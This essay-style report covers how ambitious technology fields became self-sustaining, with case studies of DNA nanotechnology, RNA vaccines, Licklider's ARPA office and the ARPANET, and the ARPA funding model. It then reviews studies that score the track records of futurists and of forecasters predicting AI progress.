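The eight fields that became self-sustaining took a median of 18 years to do so. Genetic circuits took 5 years, while clean meat took 63, counting from the 1950s, when Willem van Eelen began working on it. The median leaves out the two stalled fields, which had gone 31 and 40 years without success. Snodin gets an average of 31 years with a method that accounts for fields that have not yet succeeded.

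Nine factors were typically absent 20 years before a field became self-sustaining but present by the time it did. By then, people had produced practical designs, done practical work and built early prototypes. Someone had usually published a prominent paper, and researchers thought progress was possible and would matter. At least a small network of researchers was in regular contact, and some wealthy or powerful people wanted the technology. Funders who accepted a high risk of failure were spending more than $1 million a year on it, in 1990 dollars. In five of the eight fields, better methods of making things had arrived 10 to 25 years beforehand.

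The results on funding and networks are less informative than they look, because a self-sustaining field almost has to have both, as Snodin acknowledges. The results on prototypes are more informative, because a field could in principle attract money with theory alone. In all eight fields, the first prototype appeared after someone had started work on the technology and no later than the year the field became self-sustaining.

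Several things that visionaries work hard to secure turned out to be unnecessary. Most of the eight fields had no prestigious advocate when they became self-sustaining. Most were also not well known to the public and didn't have a goal that easily captured people's imaginations. International competition and special government attention were often missing too. These things may still help, since quantum computing probably benefited from the interest of the famous physicist Richard Feynman. O'Neill and Drexler were very good at capturing people's imaginations, but a field can apparently become self-sustaining without that.

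The two stalled fields had most of what the successful ones had. Both had received risk-tolerant funding for a decade or more, so a shortage of money can't fully explain why they stalled. Only two factors, an early prototype and freedom from opposition by mainstream scientists, were present in all eight successful fields when they became self-sustaining and absent from both stalled fields in 2020.

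Chance alone is not a very good explanation for this, even though there were 29 factors to look through. If exactly two of the ten fields lacked some factor, and chance decided which two, the probability that they would be the two stalled fields is 1 in 45, because there are 45 possible pairs. Even if all 29 factors worked like this, we would expect only about 0.6 perfect matches, and Snodin found two. The way he and Kinniment chose their fields may be a better explanation.

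### How far to trust the comparison

Snodin and Kinniment had trouble finding information about fields that had made some progress and then failed, so they used two they knew from their own social circle, which included many futurists. People in that circle like extremely ambitious ideas that most scientists reject. Two failures chosen from it would probably show scientific opposition and a lack of prototypes, even if most failed fields end because too few people are interested. We also can't estimate how often ambitious fields fail from a sample of eight successes and two failures.

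The ratings may also be biased, because for each field one person both rated all the factors and chose the year it became self-sustaining. That person might have picked a year in which several factors changed at once, which would make the factors look more closely connected with success than they were. Snodin found a suspicious spike in the data at exactly that year, though real breakthroughs could have caused it. The pair usually spent only 10 to 20 hours on a field, relied heavily on Wikipedia and English-language web searches, and often recorded a "no" when they found no evidence. One of the main results, that fields with more factors are more likely to become self-sustaining, held up fairly well when Snodin dropped three fields at random or shifted the dates by a few years.

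The hardest problem is deciding what caused what, because the data fit several explanations. Scientific opposition may have kept money and students away from Drexler's field, as Muehlhauser's comparison suggests. Or scientists may have opposed the field because it had no prototype, which may have been because the goal was too difficult, a possibility Snodin himself mentions. Opposition may also be partly a result of becoming well known, since no field faced it in its early years and it tended to appear as a field became better known.

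In their short histories, Snodin and Kinniment credit persistent individuals in three of the eight fields: clean meat, DNA nanotechnology and, less certainly, RNA vaccines. Snodin notes that these fields were comparatively small and unambitious. The fields with the grandest goals (AI, fusion power and quantum computing) got much of their early support from governments with military or other strategic interests. In this small sample, individuals made the most difference in fields that governments had little reason to support.

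### Two cases of persistence inside science

Ned Seeman, the persistent scientist behind DNA nanotechnology, was a crystallographer. He worked out the shapes of molecules by firing X-rays at crystals of them, but many proteins are very hard to crystallise. In 1982 he published a paper proposing to build a regular lattice out of DNA, which could hold other molecules in neat rows for the X-rays. DNA strands stick together where their chemical letters match, so he could choose letters that made strands join into branching shapes as well as the usual double helix.

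Seeman did most of this work himself for about two decades, but he divided the distant goal into steps that one laboratory could take. In 1991 he and a colleague reported a cube made of DNA, and in 1998 he helped make flat DNA crystals. These objects had no practical use, but other chemists could check them and try the methods. By the time he made his three-dimensional crystals in 2009, many groups had joined the field for their own reasons.

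Snodin and Kinniment say that exciting later results, such as DNA origami, drew in new groups. In DNA origami, short strands fold a long one into almost any flat shape. Paul Rothemund published the technique in 2006, so it can't explain their date of 2001. That date depends partly on the National Nanotechnology Initiative, so the programme that excluded Drexler seems to have helped Seeman. Drexler's institute had recognised Seeman's work early, awarding him its Feynman Prize in 1995. The two men's goals overlapped considerably, but Seeman began with something he could make.

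Katalin Karikó, a biochemist at the University of Pennsylvania, had a harder time with messenger RNA, which carries the instructions that cells use to make proteins. In 1990 other researchers showed that cells in a living mouse made proteins from messenger RNA injected into its muscle. In principle, doctors could use this to make a patient's body produce its own medicine. But synthetic RNA caused severe inflammation, and most funders lost interest. Karikó kept applying for grants without success, and in 1995 the university demoted her. A few years later she began working with Drew Weissman, an immunologist there who wanted to make an HIV vaccine.

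They noticed that immune cells did not react to some natural RNA the way they did to synthetic RNA. Natural RNA contains many slightly altered chemical letters, so they tried putting altered letters into synthetic RNA. In 2005 they reported that immune cells reacted far less to it. The work later won them a Nobel Prize, and both main RNA vaccines against Covid-19 used an altered letter of this kind.

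Karikó partly fits the definition of a visionary, because she was committed to RNA medicines when they had no market and hardly any official support. But her methods were routine. She worked in a university laboratory on a problem that other biologists recognised, and published the answer in a form they could test. Critics of RNA medicine had named a specific obstacle, and she and Weissman removed it. Drexler could not do the same, because Smalley objected to a whole kind of chemistry, and no single experiment could have settled his objection.

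The field depended slightly less on two people than Snodin and Kinniment suggest. They date commercial interest from 2005, but a German company, CureVac, started working on RNA medicines in 2000. CureVac continued to use unaltered RNA, so its results give some idea of what would have happened without Karikó and Weissman. In 2021 its Covid vaccine prevented 48 per cent of cases in its main trial, compared with about 95 per cent for the two vaccines with the altered letter. The comparison isn't exact, because CureVac used a lower dose and tested its vaccine against newer variants of the virus. Without the 2005 discovery, RNA vaccines would probably still have reached large trials by 2021, but they might not have been effective enough for anyone to use.

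## What happens when an established institution funds a visionary?

Unlike Karikó, who spent years asking officials for money, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider became an official with money to spend. In October 1962 the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) put him in charge of its computing research, and he used its budget to pursue a goal he had published two years earlier. He was a visionary, since almost nobody was then selling what he wanted, but he worked inside an established institution that wanted better military systems. His office later built the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

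### Licklider's goal

In 1957 Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time preparing to think, by looking for information, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements so that he could compare them. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) proposed that computers do this work while people set the goals and judge the results. At the time, users had to specify a whole problem in advance, give it to a programmer and wait, perhaps for a week. Licklider wanted a person and a machine to work through a problem together, with answers in seconds.

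A large computer cost too much to sit idle while one person thought. Licklider's solution was time-sharing, in which a computer switches between many users so quickly that each seems to have it to themselves. He expected that within 10 or 15 years "thinking centers" would combine such computers with the functions of a library, and he pictured communication lines joining the centers into a network.

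Many of these ideas came from military engineering. In 1944 the US Navy began paying for a flight simulator at MIT. Jay Forrester, who led the computer work, decided to build a general-purpose machine called Whirlwind instead. His cost estimate rose from $875,000 to almost $3 million, and the Navy planned to cut the project's annual budget from $1.15 million to $250,000, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Whirlwind survived because the Air Force needed a fast computer to track Soviet bombers. It led to SAGE, a national air-defence network in which operators worked at screens connected to computers.

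Licklider had advised on air-defence research since 1951. *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (Kita, 2003) describes his 1957 manuscript "The Truly SAGE System", in which he adapted the idea of SAGE, a system for tracking bombers, for scientists and engineers. The Air Force also helped fund his 1960 paper. Others wanted time-sharing too, including the MIT computer scientist John McCarthy, who proposed it in a 1959 memo. Licklider's own contribution was to see that a system like SAGE could become a general tool for thinking.

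### What ARPA paid for

The Defense Department founded ARPA in 1958 to prevent more surprises like Sputnik. In 1961 the Kennedy administration wanted computers to help commanders control their forces, and ARPA commissioned a study. The study did not mention time-sharing, but ARPA's director, Jack Ruina, was busy with missile defence and left Licklider largely alone. History of Information's *Licklider at the Information Processing Techniques Office* puts his first budget at $10 million a year. By 1965 the office had $15 million, far more than the Office of Naval Research, an older military funder of computing.

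In a 1962 paper, Licklider and Welden Clark called for time-sharing and graphic displays, as History of Information notes. The two goals conflicted, because early time-sharing systems could not support heavy use of a screen. Licklider chose time-sharing, and eight of the first nine organisations he funded worked on it. Kita therefore thinks that Licklider's reputation as the founder of graphical computing doesn't fit what he did in the early 1960s.

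Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, wanted computers to help people solve complex problems. He asked for a small local computer and an interactive workstation, but Licklider, his funder, told him to connect a display to a time-shared machine in Santa Monica, hundreds of kilometres away. This held Engelbart back, and he later called the first year "very unproductive". A patron with a vision of his own may give more money than an ordinary official, but he may also interfere more.

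ARPA, NASA and the Air Force kept funding Engelbart's group. In December 1968 the group demonstrated a mouse, on-screen text editing, linked documents and a video call in which two people worked on the same text. The German company Telefunken had independently developed a mouse by that autumn, so the mouse would have appeared without Engelbart, but nobody else seems to have been close to combining all these features in one working system.

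### From a memo to a network

In April 1963 Licklider sent the researchers he funded a memo addressed to members of the "Intergalactic Computer Network". He chose the grand name because he did not expect to build a network soon. He recalled in History of Computer Communications' *The Intergalactic Network* that time-sharing was taking all the effort he could organise. He also tried and failed to interest AT&T. He left ARPA in 1964, but that November he argued for the network to Larry Roberts, a computer-graphics researcher at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, who concluded that linking computers was the next hard problem.

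Licklider's goal outlasted him partly because each director of the office could choose his successor. The third director, Robert Taylor, took over in 1966 and had three terminals in his room, one for each of three computers that could not communicate with each other. He asked Charles Herzfeld, by then ARPA's director, for about $1 million to connect the research groups, and by his own account got it in 15 minutes. In Net Affair's *Charles Herzfeld*, Herzfeld says that he had heard the idea before, and that he could find the money because an ARPA director can "always kill something that is not so exciting".

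Taylor wanted Roberts to run the project, but Roberts kept refusing. ARPA paid for about 51 per cent of Lincoln Laboratory's work, so Herzfeld telephoned the laboratory's director, and Roberts accepted about a month later. "I blackmailed him into fame," Taylor says in History of Computer Communications' *Planning the ARPANET*. Most of the research groups didn't want to let outsiders use their computers, but they too depended on ARPA's money, which gave ARPA a power that the rocket clubs of the 1930s lacked.

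Roberts at first considered using a large central computer to control the network. After a meeting in 1967, Wesley Clark, a computer designer who had introduced Licklider to interactive machines in the 1950s, suggested putting a small computer at each site to handle the traffic. This made the network easier to build, because one contractor could design all the small computers without altering the large computers at the sites. Clark thought the idea was fairly obvious and said somebody else would have had it with a little more time.

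### Two other inventors of packet switching

A telephone call occupies a line from beginning to end, but a computer user sends a few characters and then pauses. Packet switching divides messages into short blocks, or packets, each labelled with its destination. A computer at each junction stores a packet briefly and sends it on when a line is free, so many users can share the same lines.

Paul Baran devised this method in the early 1960s at RAND, a research organisation that worked mainly for the Air Force. Donald Davies devised it independently in November 1965 at Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL). Davies later said he was lucky not to have read Baran's work first, because he might have thought the idea well known and done nothing more, according to History of Computer Communications' *Donald Davies*. Merton thought many discoveries that several people would have made independently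 end up with a single discoverer in this way.

Licklider had come across Baran's work, probably in an Air Force study group. In an interview held by the Computer History Museum (2016), he says he did not realise until very late that others in the ARPA group didn't know about it. Roberts learned much of what he needed at a conference in October 1967, where a member of Davies's team at NPL presented their design. He had planned to use lines that carried 2,400 bits a second, but changed to 50,000 after seeing that the NPL design used much faster lines.

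The change mattered because each junction had to receive a whole packet before passing it on. At 2,400 bits a second, a 1,000-bit packet takes 0.42 seconds to cross one line and 1.25 seconds to cross three. At 50,000 bits a second, it crosses three in 0.06 seconds. Roberts thought interactive work needed a response within 0.1 to 1 second, so the 2,400-bit lines would have been too slow for Licklider's purpose.

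| | Baran at RAND | Davies at the NPL | Roberts at ARPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Military communications that could survive a nuclear attack | Cheaper connections to time-shared computers | Sharing computers between research groups |
| Main proposal | 1964 | 1965–66 | 1967 |
| Who would build a national network | AT&T or the military | The Post Office, which ran Britain's telephones | A contractor chosen by ARPA |
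| Result | No network | A network on one site by about 1970 | Four sites in December 1969, nearly 100 by 1975 |

Packet switching would therefore have been invented without Roberts or Taylor. Licklider's influence is harder to rule out. Davies had his idea during discussions with visitors from MIT about Project MAC, a time-sharing project that ARPA paid for, so ARPA had helped create the problem he solved. Baran started from a different problem, so his work is better evidence that routine defence research would have produced packet switching anyway.

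Britain's experience suggests how long a network might have taken without a patron like ARPA. Davies could afford only a small network, and senior Post Office managers were lukewarm. *Packet Switching*, a history on the NPL's website, reports that the Post Office approved an experimental public network in 1973 and formally began the trial in April 1977, more than seven years after the ARPANET connected its first four sites. The comparison is rough, since Britain had less money and the Post Office could learn from the American network. American firms were not eager either. Some Bell Laboratories engineers told Taylor in 1967 that packet switching wouldn't work, and IBM did not bid for the ARPANET contract.

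IBM later built its own networking system, which brought in several billion dollars a year by the late 1980s. The National Research Council attributes the internet's success to its openness, in contrast to such systems. In 1973 Robert Kahn and Vinton Cerf, again with ARPA's support, designed rules that let networks with different owners exchange packets. ARPA probably affected the form and control of computer networks more than whether they were built. Without it, companies would very probably still have connected their computers by the 1980s, but customers might have had to choose between closed networks run by IBM, AT&T and others.

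The ARPANET's most popular use was e-mail, which nobody at ARPA had planned. Taylor and Roberts wanted researchers to share expensive computers, but people did that far less than they used e-mail. In the early 1970s Ray Tomlinson, an engineer at the firm that built the network, adapted a program for leaving messages on one computer so that it worked between computers.

### Xerox PARC

In 1970 Taylor joined the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), a new laboratory of the photocopier company Xerox. He recruited many researchers whom ARPA had supported, and several of Engelbart's staff moved there too. By 1973 they had built the Alto, a personal computer with a mouse and a graphical display. They connected about 100 Altos with Ethernet, a local network that Robert Metcalfe's group developed from an ARPA-funded radio network in Hawaii. In both networks, computers shared one channel, so messages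 sent at the same time collided. Ethernet machines could detect a collision, stop at once and try again after a random delay.

Fong's *ARPA Does Windows* shows how much PARC and other pioneers of the personal computer owed to government programmes. Xerox paid for the Alto, but ARPA had already paid to train many of its designers and to test many of the ideas behind it. This corrects popular histories, which trace the personal computer to Apple, Microsoft and PARC and often treat it as a triumph of private enterprise.

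PARC's researchers had freedom but little influence over what Xerox sold. The company earned a great deal from the laser printer, another PARC invention, because it fitted the copier business. Xerox's office computer, the Star, went on sale in 1981 for more than $16,000 and sold poorly. Apple's engineers had visited PARC in 1979, and in 1984 Apple introduced the much cheaper Macintosh.

The Macintosh depended on cheap microprocessors, which chip makers had developed for calculators and other ordinary products. In an interview summarised by History of Computer Communications, Licklider said that most innovations have to wait for others to be ready. He had preferred time-sharing mainly because computers were too expensive to leave idle. Cheap chips removed that reason and let most people have a computer of their own, as Engelbart had originally asked for.

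### How the ARPA model works

Other governments and agencies have tried to copy ARPA, which added "Defense" to its name in 1972 to become DARPA. In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues identify two essential features of its model: administrative flexibility and programme directors' authority to design programmes, choose projects and manage them actively.

At Licklider's office, a programme manager usually came from a university and stayed about two years. He knew the field and had his own view of where it should go. He needed approval only from the director of the office and the director of ARPA, whereas the National Science Foundation sent proposals to a panel of other scientists. A panel tends to reject an idea that half its members dislike, but an ARPA manager could go ahead if he convinced the two directors. He could also combine many contracts into one larger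 plan and bring the contractors together each year to argue about their results.

A manager who can stop failing projects early can afford to start more risky ones. Suppose a project costs $1 million a year for five years and has a 10 per cent chance of success. With $50 million, a manager who never stops a project can start 10, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. If the manager could identify and stop every failure after one year, the average project would cost $1.4 million. The manager could then start 35 projects with the same money, and the chance of at least one success would rise to 97 per cent.

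Real managers can't recognise every failure after one year, and some good projects look like failures for much longer. A programme manager with two years to show results might well have stopped Ned Seeman's long work on DNA structures. Licklider's office partly avoided this problem because its directors chose successors who shared their long-term goal.

The model also needs a suitable technology. Azoulay and colleagues recommend it for mission-oriented research in fields where existing institutions are not developing good ideas efficiently and the technology is at the bottom of its "S-curve", when progress is still slow but could soon speed up. Interactive computing in 1962 fits this description, because the computers already worked and IBM was selling them for other purposes. Drexler's assembler probably doesn't fit it, because a manager could not have bought the parts for even a crude one.

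### What evaluations have found

Most praise for the ARPA model relies on a few famous successes, so it is open to survivorship bias. Its imitators provide better tests because researchers can compare projects the imitators funded with similar ones they didn't fund. One imitator is ARPA-E, which the US government created for energy and which made its first awards in 2009.

In a 2020 study in *Nature Energy*, Anna Goldstein and colleagues compared 25 clean-energy start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with rejected applicants and other similar firms. The funded firms produced more patents than any comparison group, at roughly twice the usual rate. They also did better in business than the rejected applicants, but not significantly better than other clean-energy start-ups. This suggests ARPA-E either helped firms invent or was good at finding inventive ones. It didn't solve their later problems,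 such as paying for a factory.

A 2017 review by the US National Academies found that about half of ARPA-E's projects had published results in journals, 13 per cent had obtained patents and a quarter had attracted further funding. The reviewers thought it was too early to expect the agency to have transformed the energy system. ARPA-E chooses research in a similar way to DARPA but may produce fewer working products, because its inventions have to compete with cheap gas and coal. DARPA's customer is the armed forces, which will sometimes pay a very high price for a better weapon.

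### Are small teams better at new ideas?

If visionary groups matter because they are small, a funder might do better to support many small teams than a few large ones. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014 and scored them with the disruption index. A paper scores high when later work cites it without also citing the older work it built on.

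As teams grew from one member to 50, papers fell by about 70 percentiles in the ranking of disruptiveness, software products by 50 and patents by 30. Single-author papers were as likely as those by five-person teams to be among the 5 per cent most cited, but 72 per cent more likely to be among the 5 per cent most disruptive. Small teams also drew on older and less popular ideas, and waited longer for recognition. Most of the difference in disruptiveness remained when papers by the same person in teams of different sizes were compared, so the kinds of people who join large teams don't fully explain it.

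John Walsh, who studies science policy, suggested in The Conversation's *Want disruptive research?* that small teams take more chances because they put less money and fewer careers at risk. James Evans, who co-wrote the study, advised funders in UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech* to act like venture capitalists and pay for many small, largely unconnected efforts, most of which will fail.

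Later research has made the effect look much weaker. Alexander Petersen and colleagues showed that the index tends to fall when papers have longer reference lists, even if the papers are equally original. Suppose each later paper that cites a work has a 1 per cent chance of also citing any given reference in that work. If the work has 20 references, 18 per cent of those later papers will cite at least one of them. If it has 60, 45 per cent will. If we count only the papers that cite the work itself, the longer reference list alone lowers the score from 0.64 to 0.09.

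When Petersen and colleagues adjusted for this and other factors, the decline with team size became very small, and for teams of eight or more it became a slight rise. The safest conclusion is that small teams often produce original work, but team size alone is a poor guide to which projects deserve funding.

ARPA preferred to fund groups, since individuals could find money elsewhere and interactive computing needed people who built hardware, software and displays together. Taylor could not remember the office ever funding one person's work. A handful of people came up with the ideas for the ARPANET, but building it took many more. This history fits the title of the 2019 study better than its advice.

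### Focused research organisations and ARIA

Some scientific tools are too large for a university laboratory to build and not profitable enough for a company. A focused research organisation is a temporary non-profit team that tries to build one such tool, usually within about five years, with full-time engineers and a single leader. The non-profit Convergent Research has started most of these organisations since 2021.

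By 2026 there were about ten such teams. AllMind's *NSF Wants To Supercharge FROs*, a short news summary, credits them with large datasets, better methods of mapping the brain and a 27-fold improvement in the cost-effectiveness of proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins. It also reports that the National Science Foundation plans to spend up to $1 billion on independent research organisations. The teams' results are promising, but nobody has compared them with the results of similar projects in universities or companies. Some teams also took over existing work. One develops Lean, a language for checking mathematical proofs by computer, which Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft ten years before the team existed.

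Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) copies ARPA more directly. It opened in January 2023 with £800 million and gives fixed-term programme directors wide freedom to choose projects. Parliament protected it from abolition for ten years so that ministers could not close it after a few early failures. ARIA has also chosen Convergent Research as a partner to help launch a focused research organisation in Britain, according to Convergent Research's *Announcing our new collaboration with ARIA as an Activation Partner*.

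ARIA's first research programmes began in 2024, and most have several years left to run, so it may be too early to judge them. In 1965, three years after it opened, Licklider's old office had several time-sharing systems to show for its work but no network yet.

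## How well do visionaries predict technology?

In 1960, Licklider correctly predicted that people would work directly with networked computers, but he wrongly expected them to share large central machines. People who fund visionaries or worry about them need to know how far to trust such forecasts.

*Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post based on wide reading of old predictions, suggests that educated people nearly always underestimate what will become possible. Futurists judge this far better unless they ignore known physics, but they often expect technologies too soon and are poor at foreseeing social effects and commercial success. One reader of the post gave the example of airships, which people had expected to capture cities and sink navies.

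An older count supports some of these impressions. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared Americans' predictions with what later happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, and technical expertise helped little or not at all.

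### The Media Lab

In the 1980s the writer Stewart Brand visited MIT's Media Lab, where Nicholas Negroponte and his colleagues were working on new uses for computers. Brand's book about the visit described their projects and what they expected to follow. Gwern Branwen reread the book about three decades later and, in *Timing Technology*, judged the expectations remarkably accurate, including those of fast home internet connections and pocket-sized computers. But hardly any of the people in the book became rich from these ideas, usually because they were a few years too early or too late.

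General Magic, a company founded in 1989, foresaw the smartphone when it planned a world of small networked touchscreen devices. Such devices became popular only after Apple introduced the iPhone in 2007, and most of the profit went to Apple and Google.

Virtual reality took even longer. People had the idea in the 1950s, and companies and the Japanese government later spent heavily on it. Jaron Lanier, one of its pioneers, blamed their failure on the cost of sensors, displays and batteries. No virtual-reality project could have solved this, because small, sharp screens became cheap through the mass production of phones. Palmer Luckey, who founded the headset company Oculus, thought someone could have built his headset for a few thousand dollars in 2007 and about $500 in 2008, but nobody was paying attention. Facebook bought Oculus in 2014 for more than $2 billion. Even that may have been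 early, since more than ten years later far fewer people own a headset than a phone.

Timing is hard to predict partly because it often depends on progress in another industry. Luckey pointed out that researchers also have little reason to publish a paper concluding that their field should wait 20 years, since they would be arguing against their own jobs. Even knowing that a technology will succeed may not help an investor. There were 272 car companies in 1909, but only three became dominant, and two of those later went bankrupt.

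Gwern concludes that nobody can reliably pick the right moment to start, so society finds it through many attempts. Most fail, but one happens to begin when the missing parts have become cheap enough. He suggests that investors return to a good idea at growing intervals, perhaps 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 years after it fails. On this view, particular visionaries are replaceable, but progress would be slower without people who are too optimistic to wait.

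His evidence is a collection of striking cases, and the Media Lab was already famous when Brand chose it. To find out how often visionaries are right, we need complete lists of their predictions, including the forgotten ones.

### Scoring whole lists

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to rate each prediction on a five-point scale. The top two ratings meant that the innovation had happened, and a prediction counted as accurate if its average rating was no worse than the second-best rating.

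In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) found that about 45 per cent of the forecasts evaluated passed. The best-rated predictions included cheap worldwide communication and widespread business use of computers. The worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

About 80 per cent of Kahn and Wiener's predictions about computers and communication were right, compared with half or fewer in every other field. Albright explains that by 1967 computing and communication equipment had been getting steadily better and cheaper for some time, so Kahn and Wiener could extend an existing trend.

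They were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser considered a weaker reading of this, but they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations on which they would have accepted odds between 5 to 1 against and 5 to 1 on, or probabilities of 17 to 83 per cent. This implies that they gave each of the first 100 innovations a probability above 83 per cent, so at least 83 should have come true.

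The inventor Ray Kurzweil is probably the best-known living futurist. His supporters count 127 of 147 predictions, or 86 per cent, as right or nearly right. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, had nine volunteers judge 172 predictions about 2009 from Kurzweil's 1999 book. They rated 42 per cent true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false. For a second group of volunteers, the figures were 30 and 57 per cent.

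The programmer Dan Luu graded much more harshly. He took his forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and judged their predictions exactly as written. Kurzweil scored 7 per cent, the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10 per cent, the highest score on the list. Other forecasters were too vague to score, and most of O'Neill's predictions were about a future too distant to judge.

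Luu shows that Kurzweil exaggerated the growth in life expectancy and then assumed that it would accelerate. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and that within ten years they would gain more than a year annually. The actual gain was about 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up.

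Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, reached a more favourable conclusion. He commissioned the firm Arb Research to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom he chose because they were famous for their fiction and not for being right. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction, and Karnofsky used the predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would read documents on their phone screens, and that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars. He wrongly predicted that ground vehicles would float a foot or two above the road.

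| Forecaster | Scorer | Predictions scored | Judged right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener | Albright's panel | 100 | 45% |
| Kurzweil, about 2009 | Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% |
| Kurzweil, from a list on Wikipedia | Luu | 59 | 7% |
| Asimov | Arb Research | 52 | 44% |
| Clarke | Arb Research | 277 | 47% |
| Heinlein | Arb Research | 60 | 32% |

Arb also rated how surprising each prediction would have been at the time. Clarke got 14 of 24 difficult predictions right, Asimov 10 of 21, and Heinlein only 1 of 17. Karnofsky found Clarke's record less impressive than it looks, because many of Clarke's correct predictions amounted to saying that progress would not be very exciting.

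### Why scorers disagree

Some of the disagreement is about near misses. Karnofsky left out predictions that Arb had called ambiguous or nearly right, whereas Luu thinks near misses should count as wrong. If all the omitted predictions counted as wrong, Asimov's score would fall from 44 to 35 per cent, Clarke's from 47 to 40 and Heinlein's from 32 to 28. All three scores would still be far higher than those Luu gave the futurists on his list.

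Scorers can also get different results from the same ratings. In a later project, volunteers judged 105 of Kurzweil's predictions about 2019. About 12 per cent of their individual ratings were "true" and about half were "false". Luu instead averaged the ratings for each prediction, and only 3 of the 105 averages were closest to "true". He considers this method fairer. But averaging moves scores towards the middle of the scale, and it also reduced the share that counted as plainly false to about 30 per cent.

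Scores for vague predictions depend heavily on the scorer's judgment. Arb gave Asimov full credit for writing that computers "may well" help human creativity, a claim that Luu says no outcome could have disproved. Arb could also be too strict. A reader replying to Karnofsky's essay pointed out that Arb had marked Heinlein wrong for saying in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than 50 years. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI model score one of Asimov's articles by Arb's rules. The model gave the same score as Arb to 7 of the 10 predictions that could be compared, and generally scored the rest lower.

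The choice of predictions may affect a forecaster's score more than anything else. Suppose a forecaster gets 90 per cent of easy predictions right and 5 per cent of hard ones. The overall score would be 73 per cent with 80 easy predictions and 20 hard ones, but 22 per cent with 20 easy and 80 hard, although the forecaster's ability is the same. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his public bets, mostly by betting against other people's rash claims. As Luu points out, a forecaster who uses this method can't predict a big change until it is already very likely.

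Luu found that Kurzweil's successful predictions were mostly dull, such as the continued spread of hearing implants, so they do little to excuse his low score. But his best-known prediction is still open. Since 1999 he has said that computers will match human intelligence by 2029, and this date looks far more plausible now than it did then. He could be roughly right about the technology that matters most despite a poor overall record.

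Both reviewers had some influence over their results. Karnofsky wanted to show that forecasts of powerful AI deserve attention, and Luu accuses him of repeatedly rounding in favor of that conclusion. Luu took his futurists from someone else's list but picked his examples of good forecasters from memory. They include the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of his predictions right, and Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s. Luu attributes their success to deep knowledge of their own field. This seems plausible, but he chose them already knowing that they had forecast well.

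Knowledge of the field also helps people judge how long a trend will last. Around 2000, many futurists expected computers to keep getting faster at the same or an increasing rate, while engineering students were already learning why progress would probably slow. Even people who predict a trend correctly can draw the wrong conclusion from it. Dixon foresaw that telephone lines would become much cheaper and concluded that homes would have many of them, although he also expected mobile phones to spread quickly.

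### Early predictions about AI

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) used a database of 257 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, of which 95 gave a date for AI that could match human thinking. The dates showed no sign of converging. Among dates up to 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts, so experts disagreed with each other about as much as non-experts did.

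More than a third of the predictions placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the date they were made. Predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern. Armstrong and colleagues found no evidence for a popular explanation, that people expect AI just in time to save them from dying. A better explanation is that these forecasters had little chance to learn from their mistakes, because they had to wait decades to find out whether they were right.

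The founders of artificial intelligence made one of the worst errors about timing. In 1955, four of them proposed the Dartmouth workshop, where ten people would spend two months on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. The four expected significant progress on at least one of these problems. Armstrong and colleagues think this would have looked like the most reliable forecast available at the time, because the four included leading computer scientists and their plan was careful and detailed. But the problems proved vastly harder than the four expected.

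The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had no background in computing, yet his 1965 paper *Alchemy and AI* correctly predicted that optimism about AI would fade. He pointed out that human language is ambiguous and depends on context, and said computers could not deal with this. In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues found his criticisms astonishingly accurate. Language models have since learned to handle ambiguous sentences easily. Dreyfus was right about the methods of his day and the next few decades, but machines eventually did what the Dartmouth group had predicted.

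Armstrong and his co-authors distinguish problems that can be solved by steady work from those that need a new insight. Managers can often estimate how long steady work will take, but it is much harder to predict when an insight will come. As an example, they ask how anyone could predict when the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about prime numbers, would be solved.

### Forecasts made since 2020

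In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament for 169 people. Some were superforecasters, who had done exceptionally well in earlier contests, and others were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

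Both groups underestimated progress in AI, especially the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the probabilities each group had assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
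| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
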